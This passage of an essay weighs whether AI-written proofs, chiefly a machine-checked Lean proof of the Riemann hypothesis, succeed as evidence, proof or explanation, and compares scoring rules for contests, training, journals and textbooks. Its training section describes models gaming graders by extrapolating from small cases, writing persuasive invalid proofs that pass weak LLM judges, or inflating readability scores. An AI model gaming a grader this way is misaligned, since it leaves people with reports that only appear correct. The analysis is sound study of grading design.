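Line counts are also a poor guide to the length of a written version. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to slightly under 1,300 pages, but he bases this on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With the real figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Both estimates are unreliable because each line of the compact code probably covers more of the proof than a line of the original, and so would take more words to explain.

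When Sernau released the new editions, no mathematician had read either all the way through. Nobody seems to have tested what readers learn from them, either. The best evidence that the rewriting helped is that a mathematician soon used it to write a shorter explanation.

### The explanation in December

On December 2, Holtz (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's draft. The derivation uses a weighted sum over inert primes, which are primes that do not factor in a certain larger number system. For example, among the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1, 3 is inert but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i).

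Holtz needs to examine the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Although these values are widely spaced, any zero to the right of the line would still have a detectable effect on the sum at them. This makes the second stage of the argument simpler than in the earlier accounts, which required a limit at every point of a long range.

However, Holtz doesn't derive the arithmetic bound that the argument depends on. Holtz restates what is left to derive as a single estimate about one space, in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which may make it easier to work on. The atlas, Rubinstein's draft and Holtz's paper have all made it easier to follow how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but a reader who wants to know why the estimate is true still has to read the code.

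Among other attempts, a programmer has posted *The Riemann Handbook*, a book that presents the Lean proof as ordinary mathematics. Some of this work overlaps. One person working alone with GPT-6.2 Sol had written 35,000 lines of a shorter Lean proof, about 70% of it, when Anthropic released its own.

The GRH Polymath project aims to coordinate these efforts. Polymath projects are open online collaborations in which many mathematicians work on one problem. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed this one on Tao's blog on November 24. They want to bring together the checking and simplification and turn the code into a readable proof. They also plan to organize the earlier papers on the subject and investigate the proof's new ideas. Discussion takes place on a public forum, where newcomers can ask questions that aren't answered in a 265-page draft.

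Alpöge expects short arguments to appear fairly quickly, and the code did shrink by more than 99% in five days. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. One way to measure progress is to count how many of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses people have proved in ordinary prose, since each such proof would leave less of the argument available only in Lean.

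## When a correct conclusion should count as a failure

Critics can call the student's check of six values of n³ − n a failure because it is an invalid argument for a true conclusion. They can also call the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a failure because hardly anyone can read it, although its argument is valid and its conclusion is true. The case against the student's argument is much stronger.

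### Three verdicts on a derivation

A derivation can fail as evidence, as a proof or as an explanation. It fails as evidence if examining it gives a reader no better reason to believe the conclusion. It fails as a proof if it is invalid. It fails as an explanation if its intended readers can't use it to say why the conclusion is true. The cases so far come out like this:

| Derivation | As evidence | As a proof | As an explanation |
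|---|---|---|---|
| Six checked values of n³ − n | Weak | Fails | Fails |
| o3-mini's Putnam solution, which overlooked n = 2 | Good for n ≥ 3 only | Fails | Works for n ≥ 3 only |
| The UCLA harness's proof of First Proof's Problem 6 | Strong | Passes | Weak, even for specialists |
| OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof | Unclear without the Lean code | Not established | Untested |
| The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Close to conclusive | Disputed | Fails so far |

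The dispute in the last row is unusual because both sides mostly agree that the theorem is true and that a reader can't learn why from the code. They disagree about whether a text that nobody understands can be a proof.

### Flawed derivations

Suppose an AI system answers 100 open yes-or-no questions, giving valid proofs for 60 answers and invalid derivations for the other 40. Those 40 answers are no better than coin tosses, so about 20 of them are right. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart should be about 80% confident in any one answer, while a reader who checks the derivations can be sure of 60 answers and knows nothing about the other 40. The derivations for the 20 or so correct answers in that second group give nobody a reason to believe them.

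Final-answer grading looks harmless in a contest because the marker has an answer key and can see which 20 answers are right, but an open problem has no key.

A correct conclusion isn't always luck, though. Most olympiad answers are too specific to guess, and a model may have used sound reasoning that it never wrote down. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), an online debate about AI-written proofs, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that a human proof has more evidence behind it than its text contains. Colleagues can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. This is a reason to take an expert's flawed proof seriously, but it is a much weaker reason when the proof comes from a system with no track record in the field.

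Invalid steps are also dangerous to reuse. In its Putnam solution, o3-mini correctly concludes that 2a² + 3b² = 4c² has no solutions in positive integers, but its argument fails for this case (n = 2). The same steps would "prove" that 2a² + 7b² = 4c² has no solutions in positive integers, although a = 2, b = 2, c = 3 is a solution (8 + 28 = 36).

Some flawed derivations contain a method worth keeping. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, recall that it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Kempe's conclusion was right, as a computer-assisted proof showed in 1976, and Heawood used his technique to prove that five colours suffice. Final-answer grading would give Kempe full marks despite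 the flaw, while a pass/fail rule would give him no credit for the technique. A better marker would fail the proof but give credit for the part of the argument that works.

A derivation can also fail as a proof while still being good evidence. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), describes how experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right that the theorem was true, but the 1993 version had a serious gap, and the theorem remained unproved until Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap the following year.

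Some conclusions are so easy to check that their derivations hardly matter, because the check is itself a short valid proof that can replace a bad one. If someone claims that 83 divides 8,051, a reader can multiply 83 by 97 and ignore the derivation. The same goes for a counterexample to a conjecture, provided the conjecture is correctly stated.

The argument about training matters most in practice. Suppose a model can either try to prove its answers, which gives the right answer on half the problems, or compute a few small cases and extrapolate, which gives it on 70%. Rewarding right answers teaches the model to extrapolate, which would earn nothing if only valid proofs were rewarded. But someone has to decide which proofs are valid, and LLM judges pass many proofs that experts fail. A model trained to satisfy a weak judge may learn to write persuasive invalid proofs. Checking against an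 answer key is a crude test, but persuasive writing can't change the result, so it makes sense for developers to keep it as one requirement among several.

### The case for requiring understanding

In the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped to guarantee that programs worked by formally proving them correct, and they took mathematics as their model. De Millo and his two colleagues replied that mathematicians don't establish theorems this way. A proof is a message that a mathematician shares with colleagues, and if it interests them, they rephrase it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Each of these steps adds to everyone's confidence in the theorem. Nobody can do this with a formal verification that is too long and tedious to read, so people have to believe it blindly or not at all.

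Thurston held that mathematicians should aim to help people think more clearly about mathematics, and should be judged by whether they do. He considered theorems that nobody else learns wasted. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem caused controversy because it relied on a massive computation. Thurston thought few of the critics doubted the result. They wanted a proof that a person could understand.

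The best evidence for this view comes from Thurston's own career. As a young mathematician, he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry, and published them in papers that assumed a background few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out of it, even though many interesting questions remained. The proofs were valid, but Thurston thought they had slowed the subject down, partly because people couldn't learn from his papers and partly because they felt there was little credit left to win.

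Thurston's essay is often quoted without its context. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was replying to a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example when criticizing speculative mathematics. He was defending the integrity of that work. He also says that careful proofs are very important and rejects any weakening of the standard of proof, so the essay does not support preferring a clear argument over a valid one.

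Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, connect understanding with reliability. Experienced mathematicians form an early impression of whether an argument is convincing, which Klowden and Tao call its smell. A clear strategy for dealing with the main difficulties makes a good impression. A single sign error can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear, someone can probably repair the mistake while keeping the approach. Klowden and Tao worry that a system trained only on formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but offer little insight.

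The concern about repair applies mainly to written proofs, since a sound kernel would reject a formal proof with a wrong sign that matters. The concern about insight applies to both written and formal proofs, and from it Klowden and Tao conclude only that validity is one component of a proof's value.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go much further in *The Industrialization of Noise*. Writing about OpenAI's October release, they argue that an unreadable machine-made argument "fails to function as a proof at all". In their view, a checked proof transmits a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't take a new idea from it. They also object that AI companies can produce manuscripts almost for free, while the attention needed to digest them remains scarce.

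Their best example concerns definitions. Euler's formula states that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a hundred years before they settled which solids the theorem was about. They could settle this because they could read the proof and see where it assumed too much.

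Lean would have helped with part of that work, because nobody could have proved the formula from a definition that allowed picture frames. But it would also have accepted a proof for cubes alone, without indicating how much the theorem left out.

### The case for accepting a checked proof

The astrophysicist Angela Collier made a joke mocking a Riemann proof that neither its author nor anyone else could check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the programmer sunshowers (2026) replies that people can check it, and that many have. Lean exists to separate validity from understanding. If its logic is sound, its checkers work correctly and the formal statement has the right meaning, the theorem is true whether or not anybody understands the proof.

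It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that anyone can check without trusting the person who produced it. In the Zulip debate, Timothy Chow says the origin of any mathematical argument shouldn't matter once people have properly vetted it.

Human readers are a less dependable check, and the 1979 paper provides some of the best evidence for this. For centuries, great mathematicians wrote short, attractive proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and all of these proofs were wrong. In another case, an American and a Japanese team published contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither team could find an error in the other's. The Japanese team gave way only after a third group obtained the American result. A proof assistant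 would have rejected at least one of the two proofs.

De Millo and colleagues (1979) expected that almost no theorem would ever have a formal derivation. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes this prediction and presents case studies to show that authors can often include one without excessive effort. Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, and later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. The paper's account of how mathematicians come to trust written proofs is still convincing, but its claim that nobody can have good reason to trust an unreadable proof has not held up.

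Knowing only whether a statement is true can also be very useful. Many published results begin "If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". One of them concerns a test for prime numbers, which runs a quick check on n for each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)². If the hypothesis is true, a number that passes every check is certainly prime. A 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 checks. The 1979 paper discusses Michael Rabin's version of the test, which uses random checks and shows only that a number is very probably prime. The proof of November 2026 removed the "if" without anyone having to understand the proof. The practical gain for primality testing is small, because mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no such assumption since 2002, but the proof also removed the condition from every other theorem that had it.

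DeMillo and Lipton reply that a conditional theorem remains valid whether or not its condition is true, and that nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if" clauses. Both points are correct, but someone who needs the conclusion still needs the condition to hold. Idrissi (2026) shares most of Thurston's values but grants, in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof explains nothing. Idrissi considers such a result known but the work on it unfinished.

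*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Terence Tao that illustrates the same distinction outside mathematics. An AI system has produced a cancer treatment with a formal certificate and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understands how it was found. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. The patient needs to know whether the treatment works, and the trial is evidence that it does, but a researcher trying to design the next treatment needs to know why it works.

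Understanding also varies with the reader. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow them. Other parts were quick for the analysts and slow for the topologists. If a text had to be comprehensible to count as a proof, the same text would be a proof for some readers and not for others.

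It would also change status over time. In the 1960s, Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory. According to the 1979 paper, hardly anyone understood his argument at first, but others later connected it with more familiar ideas, and forcing became a routine subject for graduate students. It would be strange to say that Cohen had no proof until they did. The Riemann code may follow the same path, since people had shortened and partly explained it within two weeks. Cohen, however, understood his own proof and could answer questions about it.

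In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) thought that Thurston had described the kind of understanding a teacher wants to give students. Their own concern was "truth in advertising", meaning that published work should not be presented as establishing more than it does. This standard is useful for opaque proofs too. Alpöge was open about the limits of the Riemann code, so nobody had reason to expect an explanation. A paper that justifies its hardest step only with "by standard arguments" is more misleading, even if its theorem is true.

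### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He recommends a standard from Descartes, by which people know a mathematical claim only once they have examined it and convinced themselves. For example, anyone can become convinced that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a third, without taking anyone's word for it. By this standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true.

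That fairly describes one kind of knowledge, but mathematicians have it for only a small part of the mathematics they use. Thurston learned as a graduate student that people could cite generally accepted theorems without reading the proofs, and that some of these theorems had no known written proof. A mathematician who relies on them trusts colleagues, who make more mistakes than Lean's kernel does.

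DeMillo and Lipton extend the objection to the software. Lean depends on a compiler, an operating system and other programs that someone has to trust. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough, because the compiler that translates it could insert malicious code. DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one undetected false statement in a shared library would let people prove anything, and that thousands of later proofs might depend on it.

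The kernel bugs of 2026 show that the danger is real, but they call for better checkers, such as the ones Lean's developers have since added. Going back to human referees would still require trust. An appeal to authority is weakest when nobody can test the authority, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers on the Riemann proof.

Friedman's essay also helps explain what the checkers leave out. It draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. The kernel fills the skeptic's role mechanically, rejecting every step it can't confirm. A human skeptic can also ask why a condition is needed or what would happen without it, and a list of accepted steps doesn't answer those questions.

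The Riemann code therefore succeeds as evidence, and as a proof if a proof only has to be valid, but it fails as an explanation, at least for now. A single verdict of success or failure would leave out part of that assessment. People who reserve the word "proof" for something a person can understand could adopt a distinction that sunshowers takes from a former colleague, Simon Farnsworth, between a proof and a *certificate* that only a machine can verify. Under that distinction, sunshowers thinks it reasonable to say that the Riemann hypothesis does not yet have a full proof. DeMillo and Lipton don't want to ban Lean proofs, and they accept that verification gives people some rational grounds for belief.

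The remaining argument is partly about who should do the work of explaining a result. DeMillo and Lipton think whoever produces a result should have to show others why it deserves their attention. Idrissi observes that somebody has to find, connect and explain the useful results, and that this person needs time and recognition. An opaque proof leaves this job to others, so it is reasonable to fault its author even when the theorem is beyond doubt.

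### Three scoring rules

Anyone who gives a proof a single score has to decide what counts as success. Final-answer grading requires only a true conclusion, while a proof assistant's kernel requires a valid derivation. Including a mark for exposition gives some weight to Thurston's goal of human understanding.

The table shows invented marks out of 10 for four proofs of the same theorem. The average weights the three criteria equally. The correctness gate uses the same average but gives 0 to any proof that isn't fully valid.

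| Proof | Validity | Coherence | Comprehensibility | Average | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid and clear | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| B: valid but tangled | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| C: polished, with a fatal gap | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| D: readable, with one small case missing | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 0 |

The average ranks C above B, so a well-written argument that proves nothing scores higher than a valid proof. If validity gets more weight and the other two criteria share the rest equally, B overtakes C once validity counts for more than 44% of the total, but D stays ahead of B until validity counts for more than two thirds. Anyone who chooses a weight is therefore deciding how much good writing can make up for a missing step, though most people who choose one probably don't think of it that way.

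C's 9 for comprehensibility is part of the problem. Nobody can correctly explain why an invalid proof works, so C could get that mark only from someone who found it easy to read. If readers had to explain the faulty step, C might get a 3 instead, which would lower its average to 5.0, below B's. Including an impression of clarity in a score is risky. A comprehension test is safer because it already penalizes some invalid proofs.

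The gate never ranks C above B, but it can't distinguish C from D, even though D needs only a short repair. Lowering the pass mark for validity to 8 would let D pass with a score of 7.7, which would again rank it above B.

A three-part profile keeps the marks separate, so B is (10, 5, 2) and C is (3, 9, 9). A does at least as well as the others on every criterion, so it is the best proof for any purpose. The drawback of a profile is that no two of the remaining three can be ranked without deciding what the proof is for. Idrissi doubts that any single ranking from good to bad could be fair to all proofs, since a long, ugly one and a short, conceptual one may accomplish different things.

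### A contest, a training signal, a journal and a textbook

A contest has to pick a winner and be fair to people who write under time pressure. A gate with partial credit for what a contestant has proved suits it best. D would lose a mark or two for the missing case, and C would earn marks only for its valid steps. Clarity should matter only when the graders can't tell what the argument is, because extra marks for style could decide a medal. If wrong proofs waste expert time, as in First Proof, the organizers can also score them lower than a blank answer.

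The gate matters even more when the score is used for training, because a model will exploit whatever the scoring rule rewards. Under the plain average, a model could leave validity at 3, raise its other two marks from 6 to 9, and lift its score from 5 to 7 without improving the mathematics. ProofRank reports the same effect in a rerun without a correctness filter, where weaker models gained from short, readable proofs that were wrong.

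A strict gate also has a drawback in training. Every attempt at a hard problem may score 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Giving credit for each lemma the model proves would help, provided the lemmas are useful steps towards the theorem.

Rewarding only validity can also leave irrelevant material in proofs. In slides comparing AI-generated Lean proofs with versions cleaned up by hand, Macbeth (2025) found that much of one AI-generated solution was irrelevant. The systems had been rewarded only for producing proofs, not for making them short or good. Developers could reward clarity among valid proofs, or leave a valid proof unchanged and train a second model to explain it.

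A journal gains most from the profile because it has time to ask for revisions. The editor can ask B's author to rewrite the proof and D's to add the missing case, and reject C unless someone can fill the gap. A proof must still be valid to be published, but its author can use the separate marks to see what to fix.

Riehl proposed a stricter condition, that mathematicians should not accept AI-written text as a proof until a proof assistant has checked it. Chow worried that this was a double standard, then decided that a double standard might be useful. Chow also foresaw that some authors would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. Applying the same rule to everyone would remove that temptation, but in 2025 such a rule would have been far too demanding in most fields. AI systems that write Lean code have since made it much more realistic.

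Journals also distribute credit. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that solving problems was a good proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but has become a bad one now that AI makes them abundant. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned in the past. The company that certified a theorem and the mathematician who later explained it could then each get credit for what they did, and B's author would have less reason to pretend that a tangled proof was finished.

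DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where a representative would have to defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. Journals could adopt this test. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme certifies nothing, but the questions would soon expose a speaker who can't explain why the main step works. That makes the talk a better test of comprehensibility than a referee's mark for exposition.

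A textbook proof must be valid, but the choice among valid proofs should depend on what the intended readers can learn from them. An author writing about n³ − n would choose the proof that uses three consecutive integers over the table of remainders, although both deserve full marks in a contest. B doesn't belong in the book, but the author could cite it to assure readers that the theorem is true. The author can also print an incomplete argument, such as a picture or a few checked cases, as long as they call it a sketch and don't claim that it proves anything. For example, the student's six values of n³ − n would make a good opening to the chapter.
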